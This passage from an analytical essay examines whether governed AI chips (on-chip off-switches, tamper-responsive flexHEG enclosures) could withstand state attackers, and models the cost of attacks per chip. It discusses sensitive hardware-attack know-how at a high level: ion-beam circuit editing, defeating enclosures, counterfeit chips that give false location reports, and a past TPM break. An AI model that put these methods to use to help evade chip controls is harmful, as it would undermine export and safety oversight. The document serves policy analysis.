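Petrie adds that the features on the most advanced chips are too small for the most common ion-beam tools to edit precisely. This helps more against a criminal group that buys its tools second-hand than against a state, which can buy or build less common ones.

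The main attacker Petrie has in mind is a secret non-state project, not a state. The project has about $1 billion and wants to unlock chips in bulk, and he counts the design as successful if it prevents unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. An attack would therefore have to cost roughly $100,000 per chip to put 10,000 chips beyond the project's budget. He calls defence against a state that openly attacks its chips the "ambitious" case. Such a state might know secret weaknesses in the cryptography or have a role in making the chips.

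The calculation with *p* also assumes that the attacker must defeat the blocks one at a time. If all 10,000 blocks are copies of one circuit, they share the same mistakes, and an attacker who finds one in the licence check may be able to exploit it on every block. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip, with different cryptographic methods and, for some blocks, no cryptography.

In his example of a block without cryptography, the block and the licence issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and every licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years, an attacker who had kept every licence would know at most half the bits. To forge a licence, the attacker would have to guess about 25 of its 50 bits, which would take around a year with a one-second delay per guess. That is good protection for a chip that is already five years old, provided the attacker cannot interfere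 with the delay.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences. Attackers can disturb a chip's power supply, as Gaasedelen did with the Xbox One, or work out its secrets from signals it leaks (a side-channel attack). Protecting smart cards and payment terminals against these attacks takes extra area, power and design effort, and Ansari thinks the published design does not account for these.

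The point about side channels applies mostly to the variants of Petrie's block that store secrets, because the main type contains only a public key and so has no secret to measure. Every version would need space for defences against power disturbances, but the blocks could be made larger. If each were five times as large, 10,000 of them would still use only 2.5% of an H100's transistors. The obstacle would then be commercial, because buyers have been willing to give up little performance for security.

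Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured Petrie's design or tested it against physical attack. The companies that design AI chips would have to cooperate, and they have reason to hesitate because a flaw in the blocks could shut down a customer's chips.

### A guarded box around the chip

The other design that this view relies on, flexHEG, puts most of the defence outside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor.

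The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the box, so it can read the data and instructions that go in and out. It can sign statements about them without revealing the details, for example that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. It can also enforce rules, and a group of governments could jointly hold the power to change them. It can stop the AI chip from operating if the owner does not install a firmware update every three months or so.

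Sensors in the enclosure detect attempts to open it. The system then erases its secrets, including the key that signs its statements. It can also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip so that the chip never works again.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a tamper-evident box is enough to check how a chip has been used. For a promise about future use, the box has to destroy the chip before its holder can disable the guarantee processor, because the holder may later stop caring about being caught. They suggest a voltage surge from charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing chips, or one-time switches spread through the chip, which its designers would have to include from the start. A more experimental option is a thin layer of material that burns hot enough to ruin the chip. A battery would keep the tamper sensors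 running when the power is off.

Petrie and Aarne also consider a box without a battery. Its walls would act as a physically unclonable function, so breaking them would destroy the key. The chip could store its firmware encrypted with this key, so that it could not start once the key was lost. But a state would need only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to revive every chip it had opened, and they note that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak one. The leak would bring an attack that had seemed to require repeating on each chip much closer to a class break.

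Heat makes the enclosure difficult to build. One Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. The air or liquid that carries this heat away has to either exchange heat at the enclosure's wall or pass through the enclosure, which requires openings that an attacker could get in through.

It would be easier to put a whole server or rack in one box, since the box would not have to fit closely around each chip. But the more chips a box holds, the more often one will fail, and for security nobody should open the box to repair it. A larger box also makes attacks scale better. If a state could free all 72 processors in an Nvidia NVL72 rack by breaching one box, the cost per chip would fall by a factor of 72. Designers who want attacks to scale badly should prefer small boxes, even though large ones will probably be ready sooner.

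Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale whose enclosures protect them well enough to earn the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone did break an older IBM device. But these devices protect processors that are easier to cool than an AI chip, and the absence of a public break is weak evidence that states couldn't break them, for the same reason as with the Xbox One.

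Petrie and Aarne, who have studied the problem closely, themselves believe that states can probably compromise the best current enclosures. They say the cost of compromising each additional device is difficult to estimate. This is a serious gap in the view, because the claim that attacks do not scale depends on that cost.

Ansari also points out that putting the defence in one place makes it easier to strengthen but creates a single point of failure. An attacker who gets past the enclosure and controls the guarantee processor controls everything it was guarding. Petrie's security blocks have the opposite problem, since there are many but each is exposed. A chip could have both defences. Petrie lists enclosures among the extra protections for his blocks, and an attacker would then have to open the enclosure without triggering it before starting on the blocks.

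Early versions of flexHEG may not be meant for such an attacker. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they say early ones "may need to compromise on security" and that meeting a very high standard could take several years. Physical protection might at first consist largely of locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. Petrie and colleagues expect inspections, whistleblower rewards and ordinary spying to make up for some of the flaws.

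Petrie and Aarne are similarly cautious in their plan for a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. The programme would first develop a box that shows evidence of tampering, which they think could be ready in one to three years. Stopping a state that attacks openly could become a separate project, and they suggest that governments with access to classified research might be better placed to judge whether it is possible. They acknowledge that people have defeated some of the seals used in the Cold War, but they think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing.

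### What protection against a state still requires

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Aidan O'Gara and colleagues wrote after a workshop in August 2024, lists the research that is still missing. Petrie is one of its ten authors, so the paper is not fully independent of the two designs, but it also draws on hardware security specialists from several universities.

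The paper calls a device tamper-proof only if tampering is beyond the capabilities and budget of every relevant attacker. By that definition, a device could be tamper-proof against a company but not against a state. Nobody knows which attackers most of the components in a governed chip could withstand. The paper recommends retesting existing trusted execution environments, counters and secure memory on the assumption that the chip's owner is the attacker and has a great deal to gain.

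The same applies to existing anti-tamper techniques. Much of the research concerns smart cards and small controllers that use little power, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts, run at gigahertz speeds and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. Testing may be difficult without help from the companies that design AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with reprogrammable chips instead if those companies refuse.

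False alarms are another problem. Even if each enclosure gave a false alarm only once in 1,000 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each in its own enclosure, would have about 100 a year. If each alarm destroyed an expensive chip, the owner would want less sensitive sensors, which would help a careful attacker. Erasing the keys instead would make false alarms less expensive, but it would also do less to stop a state that only wants the computing power.

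The sensors also need power constantly, even while the chip is in a warehouse or on a ship. The paper compares this to keeping frozen goods cold in transit. It suggests backup batteries inside the enclosure that respond if someone removes the larger ones outside it.

Attacks are getting easier in some ways, because electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper and methods for reading side channels keep improving. But chips now have smaller features and more layers, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the right circuit. This complexity also makes it harder for an inspector to find a hidden change, so it supports the claim that attacks are too expensive to scale but weakens the claim that they can be detected.

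The paper also cites reports from November 2023 of factories in China that took apart Nvidia's gaming graphics cards and rebuilt them for use in AI data centres. This was far easier than the attacks Ansari has in mind, because nobody had to defeat a tamper-responsive enclosure or edit a circuit. But it shows that physically modifying large numbers of units can be worthwhile once the work becomes routine. Whether an attack scales depends on how much skill and machine time each chip needs after the engineers have worked out the method. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that components could check one another's identity and refuse to work in new combinations, which would make this kind of rebuilding harder.

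People who hold this view also see some protection in how quickly AI chips go out of date. If a generation is useful for about three years and the next one fixes its flaws, an attacker who needs two years to find a way in has only one year to benefit from it. This argument applies better to a small group than to a state that can start work on each new generation as soon as it appears.

### What the view takes for granted

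Ansari's claim about scaling applies only to per-chip attacks. In the cost formula from Rohlf's argument, it means that the per-chip cost *c* is high, but it does not limit what a state can achieve by paying the one-off cost *F*.

Ansari says that a state's laboratory can fully reverse engineer a chip, and that laboratory attacks do not scale. But a state could take apart a few dozen chips, reconstruct the design and look for a mistake that it can exploit on all the others without a laboratory. The view therefore holds only if the design contains no such mistake, or at least none that a state can find while the chips are still useful, and if the licence issuer keeps its signing keys secret.

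This view also depends on honest manufacture. Ansari considers the risk that a state might insert a weakness during design, fabrication or packaging more serious than laboratory attacks, because one change could affect a whole production run. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips, and Petrie and colleagues propose that all the parties monitor the supply chain.

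The argument about detection also assumes that the chips' holder fears being caught. Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theoretic model of when states would keep to an agreement on AI. In their summary, the agreement is stable if three conditions hold: quick detection keeps a cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75%, states believe the chance of catastrophe without coordination is at least 10%, and winning is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

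These thresholds fit a short calculation. Let the existing balance be worth 1, and let both losing the race and a catastrophe be worth nothing. If *k* is the chance of catastrophe, *w* the cheater's chance of winning and *v* the value of winning, cheating is worth

$$(1 - k)\,w\,v = 0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$$

or almost exactly as much as keeping the agreement. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 2% would get 1.10 and would have a reason to cheat. If faster detection reduced its chance of winning to 60%, the figure would fall to 0.88 and it would do better to comply.

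Evidence of tampering can deter a state only if its rivals would learn of it early enough to respond. Inspecting a seal once a year may be too slow if a year's lead would decide the race.

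## The view that a state with chip factories can leave the system

Both views so far assume that the state needs governed chips. A console pirate needed an Xbox, because only an Xbox could run Xbox games and he could not build one. A state that wants to train an AI system can use any good enough chip. If it can make such chips without a governance mechanism, it does not have to open an enclosure or steal a key.

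This is why Rohlf wants the mechanism in every sufficiently powerful chip. Otherwise, he writes, an adversary "will just choose the shortest path to the compute they require". By April 2024, when he was writing, China had signalled that it would start at least 18 semiconductor projects that year, though he acknowledged that chips of the restricted class might be several years away.

People who want governed chips accept much of this. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for the guarded-box design, argues that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure that no credible effort could flout them. Without that assurance, governments would still worry mostly about who gets more powerful systems first. A rival making unrestricted chips in its own factories would be such an effort.

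A state's cheapest way to get usable chips also limits how strong a lock is worth building. In October 2026 a Chinese university paid about $123,000 for two Nvidia H200 chips, or $61,500 each, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. If a similar chip were governed and cost another $100,000 to unlock, roughly the cost Petrie's off-switches would have to impose, a state would pay $161,500 per usable chip. If the state could make enough equivalent chips for less, it would stop buying governed ones, and a stronger lock would make no difference.

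### What a perfect lock can deny

A factory's output is limited, however, so quantity matters as well as price. Suppose a state has the electricity, buildings and money to use 10 units of compute. Imports could supply all 10, and its own factories could supply 3. A perfect mechanism on the imports would leave the state with 3 units, a loss of 7. If home production reached 9, the loss would be only 1 unit.

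An imperfect mechanism loses its value sooner. If it blocks a share *s* of the imported chips, and home production is *H*, the state's loss is

$$L = \max(0,\; 10s - H)$$

A mechanism that fails on one chip in ten leaves the state 6 units worse off when home production is 3 units, and no worse off when it is 9. As the state's factories improve, the mechanism has to fail on a smaller share of chips to have any effect.

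This assumes that the state cannot use more than 10 units. If it wants all the compute it can get, home-made chips add to imports instead of replacing them, and a perfect lock denies it all 10 units whether home production is 3 or 9. China now seems closer to this case. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, says that Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

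The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that smuggled Nvidia chips provide 22% of China's AI computing resources and that computers Chinese companies use remotely overseas provide another 24%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. A location check could help only with the smuggled chips, because a rented chip in Malaysia is where its paperwork says it is. A licence that depended on who was using the chip might restrict the use of both.

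Washington has tried to stop the rentals by law instead. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power above a certain threshold. Korea JoongAng Daily cites reports that the Chinese AI company Moonshot abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia, and that another, Zhipu, might have to delay its next model from November to 2027. The new rule would not have caused this much trouble so quickly if Chinese factories could easily have supplied the missing computing power.

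### Four ways to get chips without the lock

A state leaves the system most completely by designing and making ungoverned chips at home, because no foreign vendor then holds a key to them. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that, by some measures, the best commercial AI chips from Huawei, China's leading designer, are roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. But the newspaper notes that no single country can build an advanced AI chip on its own, and Chinese factories still use foreign machines. Under the Match Act, toolmakers would need American permission even to service restricted machines already in China, according to Eastland. An earlier version of the act would have banned that servicing.

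A state could also copy a governed design and leave out the mechanism. This would save much of the design work, which costs more than $500 million for a leading AI chip, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But attackers at RAND's highest level already have budgets that large, and the state would still need a factory that could make the copy. Petrie's scattered security blocks would be a nuisance to someone copying a finished chip, but much less of one to someone who had stolen the design files and could see which circuits to delete.

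A state without a leading-edge factory can have a foreign one make its chips through a front company. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. If the allegation is true, this route has worked on a far larger scale than any known laboratory attack on chips. A rule that applied only to Nvidia's products would not have stopped it, since Huawei would have been ordering its own designs. The rule would have to bind the manufacturer, which sees every customer's design and could refuse to make AI chips that lack a governance mechanism.

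Finally, a state could make counterfeits that pass as governed chips and report falsely. This is useful mainly to a covertly adversarial state, since an openly adversarial one need not pretend. The counterfeit needs a key that the verifier accepts, which the state would have to extract from a genuine chip or get from an insider. It may not need leading-edge fabrication, because a cheap device with a genuine chip's key could answer location checks from an approved data centre while the real chip worked somewhere else. An operating licence would be harder to evade this way, because the real chip needs the licence to run.

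### The dispute over the H20

Critics also fear that governing chips would make buyers suspicious of foreign hardware and so bring ungoverned chips sooner. Their main example is China's treatment of Nvidia since 2025.

The H20 is a less advanced chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The US government restricted its sale there in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. The statement, as quoted there, describes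 no specific flaw.

Lawmakers did propose the Chip Security Act, but CSIS notes that the draft avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches. The bill was therefore better evidence that the United States wanted to track chips than that it planned to turn them off.

MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered within a week. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he denied that the company's chips had any of these and argued that they never should. He compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. His historical example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read the messages the chip protected. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and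 the government's access made users trust it less.

Reber did approve of monitoring software that customers choose to use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is monitoring software, but it will no longer be optional for some overseas customers.

Despite his denial, by mid-August the authorities in Beijing had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Business Day's *China warns local firms on Nvidia's H20 chips after backdoor claims* (2025) reports that Nvidia replied that the chip was not for government infrastructure. Regulators also asked Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to explain their purchases, according to *Nvidia's H20 chips under fire in China* (Kumar). In September the internet regulator told companies to cancel orders for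 a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several companies had expected to buy tens of thousands of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

President Trump then allowed sales of the more powerful H200, and much the same thing happened. In January 2026 Chinese officials told customs agents to block it, according to Reuters' sources cited in HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that companies could buy it only when "necessary", which officials did not define. In November Nvidia was selling it only in small numbers because Beijing had been slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Nvidia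 has since said that it stopped selling the H200 to China.

Nvidia still had the largest share of the Chinese AI-chip market in the first half of 2026, with 34% to Huawei's 28%, according to IDC figures reported in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). But Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44% in a year, while Huawei's had risen by more than half.

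### Whether mandates speed up substitution

CSIS treats the H20 as an early example of a wider problem. If American chips come with American enforcement built in, foreign buyers have a reason to pay for chips that don't. CSIS compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control through its software. It also expects Beijing to present even a narrow tracking rule as proof that China needs its own chips. Beijing used earlier export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers.

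The events in China fit this argument, but they also fit other explanations. American export controls had already limited what Nvidia could sell, and China wanted its own chip industry well before anyone proposed the Chip Security Act. Experts disagreed about the motive for the H200 restrictions, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). The motives they suggested were support for domestic chipmakers, security concerns and leverage in trade talks.

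If Nvidia's denial is true, the H20 also had no mechanism, so the dispute cannot show how China would react to a chip that had one. It does show that a bill in Congress was enough to give the regulator something to cite. This is a problem for the critics too, because leaving the mechanism out may not earn a vendor much trust.

Chinese buyers seem to have been much less worried than their government. BGR reports that they had ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, nearly three times Nvidia's stock. Even institutions with military ties kept looking for Nvidia products. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that Washington had blacklisted for such ties. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips by name, though a winning bid does not prove delivery. In China, at least, the pressure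 to switch has come mostly from the state, not from customers who distrust the chips. A mandate could still speed up substitution by giving the state a better excuse to push for it.

CNAS (2024) had argued the opposite before the dispute, saying that good mechanisms would allow narrower export restrictions and so give foreign companies less reason to remove American parts from their supply chains. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has similarly argued that dependence on American chips could discourage Chinese companies from developing their own. On this view, China might replace American chips more slowly if it were sold governed chips than if it were sold none.

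Governed chips should be compared with a ban, since that is often the alternative, rather than free trade. But when Washington offered H200 chips, Beijing turned most of them away even though Chinese companies wanted them. A government determined to build its own industry may refuse governed chips for the same reason. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones let evasion continue. Governed chips might allow something in between, but only if the rival agrees to buy them.

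### How long the gap might last

The gap between what China can import and what it can make may last for years. Ansari cites one author who puts self-sufficiency "years if not decades away" and another who finds that some Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. CNAS estimated that strong mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Ansari notes that widespread deployment would take another four years. Work that began at the end of 2026 would therefore take full effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, by which time there might be much less left to deny China.

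Simple location checks could be ready sooner. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. So the mechanisms that can be ready while the gap is widest are also the least able to resist a state.

Most states have no leading-edge factories. As of 2023, Ansari notes, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors. A state without factories could still buy ungoverned chips from someone else, and CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit from any distrust of American chips. Those companies would probably need one of the same three manufacturers, so a rule that covered the manufacturers would also cover them. Such a rule would not cover Huawei, which has few chips to spare for export while China is short of them. If that changed, any government willing to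 buy from Huawei could leave the system without building a factory.

An agreement could cover factories as well as chips. Ansari describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and another proposal to monitor a chip factory's electricity use to check that it has shut down. Finding a secret factory would be a separate problem. China would also have to agree, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a system run by the few that make them, mainly the United States. Joint control by several governments, as in flexHEG, might make the terms easier to accept. The agreement could also offer access to better chips, but a government that expected to make its own within a few years would have little reason to accept.

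## What a laboratory attack costs per chip

A rough price per chip is enough to test Ansari's claim that laboratory attacks do not scale. In the formula from Rohlf's argument, freeing *n* chips costs *F* + *cn*, where *F* is a one-off cost and *c* is the cost per chip. A state can afford almost any *F*, so Ansari is right only if *c* is too large to pay thousands of times.

When an attack needs a scarce instrument such as a focused ion beam, *c* has two main parts. Each chip takes up instrument time, and the laboratory ruins some of the chips. Suppose a chip spends *t* days on an instrument that costs *k* per day, the laboratory destroys a share *d* of the chips it works on, and each chip costs *P*. The cost per working chip is then

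$$c = \frac{k\,t + d\,P}{1-d}$$

Dividing by 1 − *d* spreads the cost of the failures over the chips that survive.

### A worked case

No state has published its figures, so this example uses assumed ones. A state wants to free 100,000 governed chips worth $30,000 each. That quantity is realistic, since O'Gara and colleagues note that leading developers typically train on large clusters, some with more than 100,000 chips. The state buys 200 ion-beam instruments at $3 million each. Each instrument processes one chip a day and destroys one in ten.

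At that rate the laboratory gets through 100,000 chips in 500 days. But the destroyed chips take up instrument time too, so to end up with 100,000 working chips it has to process about 111,000, which takes 556 days. The cost per working chip is

$$\frac{200 \times \$3{,}000{,}000 + 11{,}111 \times \$30{,}000}{100{,}000} \approx \$9{,}300$$

or less than a third of the chip's price. The total is about $933 million, which is just within the $1 billion budget at the top of RAND's scale.

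This estimate leaves out salaries. A staff of 1,000 at $200,000 a year each would add about $3,000 per chip and take the total over $1.2 billion. The estimate also counts the full price of the instruments against a single batch of chips, although the state could use them again on the next generation.

Ansari wrote of thousands of chips rather than 100,000. Under the same assumptions, a state with ten instruments could free 5,000 chips in 556 days. It would spend $30 million on the instruments and lose about $17 million worth of chips. That total of $47 million is too much for an operation at RAND's fourth level but cheap for one at the fifth. So if a governed chip takes about a day to free, Ansari's claim is wrong for the states that matter most.

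The claim is stronger if each chip takes much longer to attack. Petrie's off-switch design puts up to 10,000 security blocks on a chip. If an attacker must make one edit per block and each edit takes a minute, a chip with 10,000 blocks would occupy an instrument for about seven days. The same 200 instruments would then need 9.5 years to process 100,000 chips and 10.6 years to produce 100,000 working ones, by which time the chips would be long out of date.

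A state in a hurry could buy more instruments. The table shows what it would need to free 100,000 chips in the original 556 days. The figures exclude *F* and salaries, and are based on instruments running day and night.

| Time per chip | Share destroyed | Instruments needed | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 hours | 10% | 54 | $5,000 |
| 1 day | 10% | 200 | $9,300 |
| 1 day | 50% | 360 | $40,800 |
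| 7 days (10,000 edits) | 10% | 1,389 | $45,000 |
| 7 days (10,000 edits) | 50% | 2,500 | $105,000 |

Raising the share of chips destroyed from 10% to 50% adds nearly as much to the attacker's costs as making the work seven times slower, because AI chips are expensive. Ruining smart cards costs a laboratory almost nothing, but 100,000 ruined AI chips at $30,000 each cost $3 billion. A designer can therefore gain a lot by making a chip break easily when someone tampers with it, although owners will tolerate only so many false alarms.

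Seven days of editing per chip would not by itself stop the secret $1 billion project that Petrie has in mind. With 200 instruments making 10,000 edits on each chip, the project could have 10,000 working chips, the number Petrie wants to keep it from getting, in about 386 days. The work would cost $633 million, or $63,300 per working chip, leaving more than a third of the budget for finding the method.

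The calculation still assumes that the laboratory loses 10% of chips, even though it now makes 10,000 edits on each one. To keep losses that low, it could make only about one fatal slip in 95,000 edits. At the rate assumed earlier, one slip in 1,000 edits, almost no chips would survive. The design's strength therefore comes mostly from the way small errors add up, and nobody yet knows what the error rate would be.

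The number of edits is also uncertain. Petrie suggests giving each block several copies of its usage counter, so that freeing it takes more than one edit, which could double or triple the work. An attacker who needs to free only most of the blocks would have less to do. He might also find a way to affect many blocks at once, perhaps by disturbing the chip's power supply. To counter this, Petrie suggests having the blocks run their checks at random times, so that no single disturbance affects them all.

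Most proposals for governed chips have far fewer than 10,000 separate locks. The CNAS design has one security module per chip, so it is closer to the one-day case or something faster.

### Six or seven hours with an ion beam

Real figures for both *F* and *c* are rare, because states don't publish them and pirates rarely do. Some of the best come from Christopher Tarnovsky, the former NDS employee who later set up his own laboratory. In February 2010 he announced that he had read the contents of a security chip made by the German manufacturer Infineon. One version of the chip served as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores a computer's encryption keys. As many as 100 million computers contained a TPM, made by Infineon or another company.

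Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010) reports that Tarnovsky spent six months on the project and that the reverse engineering would have cost about $200,000 at commercial rates. Once he had a working method, he could get at another chip's data in six or seven hours. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) puts the project at about nine months and the microscope time at $350 an hour.

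Together these give *F* = $200,000 and, if Tarnovsky needed the microscope for the whole six or seven hours, a *c* of $2,100 to $2,450. After about 90 chips, an attacker would have spent more on repeating the attack than on discovering it. In that sense the attack scaled badly. *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson 2010) quotes Joerg Borchert, a vice president at Infineon, which made the chip. He called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the standard for these chips, said it had never claimed that they could withstand someone with enough time, equipment, skill and money.

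Borchert's point was reasonable for personal computers, because hardly anyone would pay more than $2,000 to read the keys of a randomly chosen laptop. But the Infineon chip cost pennies when Tarnovsky bought it in bulk, whereas an AI chip might cost $30,000. At $2,300 per chip, the same attack would add less than 8% to the price of an AI chip. Attacking AI chips in bulk would therefore make sense even at a cost that protects ordinary computers quite well.

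An AI chip can be expected to take longer than six or seven hours, though, because Tarnovsky's target was much smaller and simpler. He also wanted only the data. Wilson reports that the chip did not fail while Tarnovsky read it, but a state that wants computing power has a harder task, because it needs the processor to keep running at full speed for years. The reports include no case of Tarnovsky putting a chip back into service.

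Other details suggest that a state could do better than Tarnovsky did. He worked mostly on his own and told Wilson that the project took so long less because of the vendor's defences than because of "me learning how to do it". A follow-up post by the security company IOActive (2011) divides the six months into about four spent on problems common to every chip of that generation and about two on analysing this one. The same techniques applied to security chips from several other manufacturers. Most of *F* therefore went on work that applied to a whole generation of chips. A state laboratory that works on chips all year round has already done that work, and could perhaps have finished the attack on the Infineon chip in two months.

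Tarnovsky's attack may also have been less of a per-chip attack than Borchert suggested. Redmondmag points out that someone who had copied the manufacturer's code from one chip could use it to make counterfeits. Robertson reports Tarnovsky's claim that the method worked on the whole Infineon family, including chips used in satellite-television equipment and the Xbox 360. A pirate could then open only a few chips and sell any number of console accessories without paying Microsoft for a licence.

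Designers can try to raise *c* with better packaging. O'Gara and colleagues suggest embedding components in materials that are hard to work with, to make an industrial process more expensive for an attacker to set up. This would help more against bulk unlocking than against a laboratory that needs to read only one chip. It is also one of the few defences designers could add without changing the processor.

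The trusted execution environments on sale today are much easier to attack than the Infineon chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes an attack from October 2025 that took about 15 minutes and let researchers forge an Intel attestation that passed at the highest level of trust. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* points out, about similar attacks, that the products' makers never claimed they could resist someone with physical access. A governed chip built from the same parts would have to resist such an attacker.

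### How certifiers score an attack

Governments and banks have long needed to compare attacks on small chips, and smart card certifiers use a points system to do so. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the version used in Europe. Evaluators look for ways to break a card and score each attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment it requires. Harder attacks get more points.

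Evaluators score every attack twice and add the two scores. "Identification" covers working out the attack and showing that it succeeds, and "exploitation" covers repeating it on another card using written instructions. These correspond roughly to *F* and *c*. According to a presentation by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, a total of 15 or less earns no rating. A card resists attackers of basic ability at 16 to 20 points, enhanced-basic at 21 to 24, moderate at 25 to 30, and high at 31 or more. Its rating can be no higher than its lowest-scoring attack allows.

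The table uses ENISA's points to score two hypothetical attacks, one by a hobbyist and one by a state laboratory. The hobbyist has an expert's skills and cheap tools. The laboratory has several kinds of expert and several kinds of expensive instrument, but no inside information. A real evaluator's scores might differ from these by a few points.

| Factor | Hobbyist, finding the attack | Hobbyist, repeating it | State, finding the attack | State, repeating it |
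|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Several experts: 7 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | 30 to 99: 2 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 | Several bespoke types: 7 | Bespoke: 6 |
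| Subtotal | 11 | 7 | 21 | 13 |
| Total | | 18 (basic) | | 34 (high) |

The system handles class breaks sensibly. If an attacker finds a master key that every card shares, repeating the attack adds no points, because the next attacker can use the key. The state's attack would then score 21 points instead of 34, and the card's rating would drop from the top band to the second lowest. Huang's attack on the first Xbox, which exposed a secret shared by every console, would score about 11, so the console would get no rating.

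But a card can get the highest rating even if a state could break it. If the state's 34-point attack were the easiest one the evaluators found, they would rate the card as resistant to attackers with *high* potential. The points measure how hard an attack is for attackers in general, and a state has already paid for most of what makes this one hard. Even Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip comes close to the top band, though he was one man with a small company. It would score between 28 and 31, depending on how many chips he used up, if his microscope counted as bespoke equipment.

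The scale also stops distinguishing between attackers at the level of resources where a state begins to differ from a well-funded pirate. ENISA counts most equipment costing more than €200,000 as bespoke, and an attack scores the same whether the attacker has one such instrument or 200. The points for repeating an attack measure the work on one more card, not on 100,000. An attack that takes just under a day per chip earns 3 points for time, and one that takes just under seven days earns 4. In the worked case, going from one day per chip to seven raised the total time from 500 days to 9.5 years.

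ENISA treats an attack as "not practical" if developing it would take too many samples, with a limit of 2,000 for products made in large numbers. This makes sense for a criminal buying bank cards, but a state with 100,000 governed chips could use up 2,000 of them, worth $60 million at $30,000 each, and still have 98% of its stock. A state could therefore use some attacks that certifiers would dismiss, including ones that rarely succeed on any one chip but reveal something valuable when they do.

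Evaluators also have much less time. ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, about half of what Tarnovsky spent on the Infineon chip and a tiny fraction of what a thousand people could do in a year. But the manufacturer may give evaluators design documents and samples with some of the defences switched off. If an attack would clearly work given more time, they can also estimate how long it would take instead of finishing it. Three months of an evaluator's work may therefore uncover more than three months of an outsider's, but a large gap in effort remains.

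ENISA identifies a shortage of skilled operators that money cannot immediately fix. Only a small number of people have the experience to operate the most expensive instruments well, and an attacker often has to hire the operator along with the machine. The worked case needs 200 instruments running day and night, so it might need several hundred such people. A country with its own chip industry will already have some of them in its failure-analysis laboratories, but other countries could find operators harder to get than the instruments.

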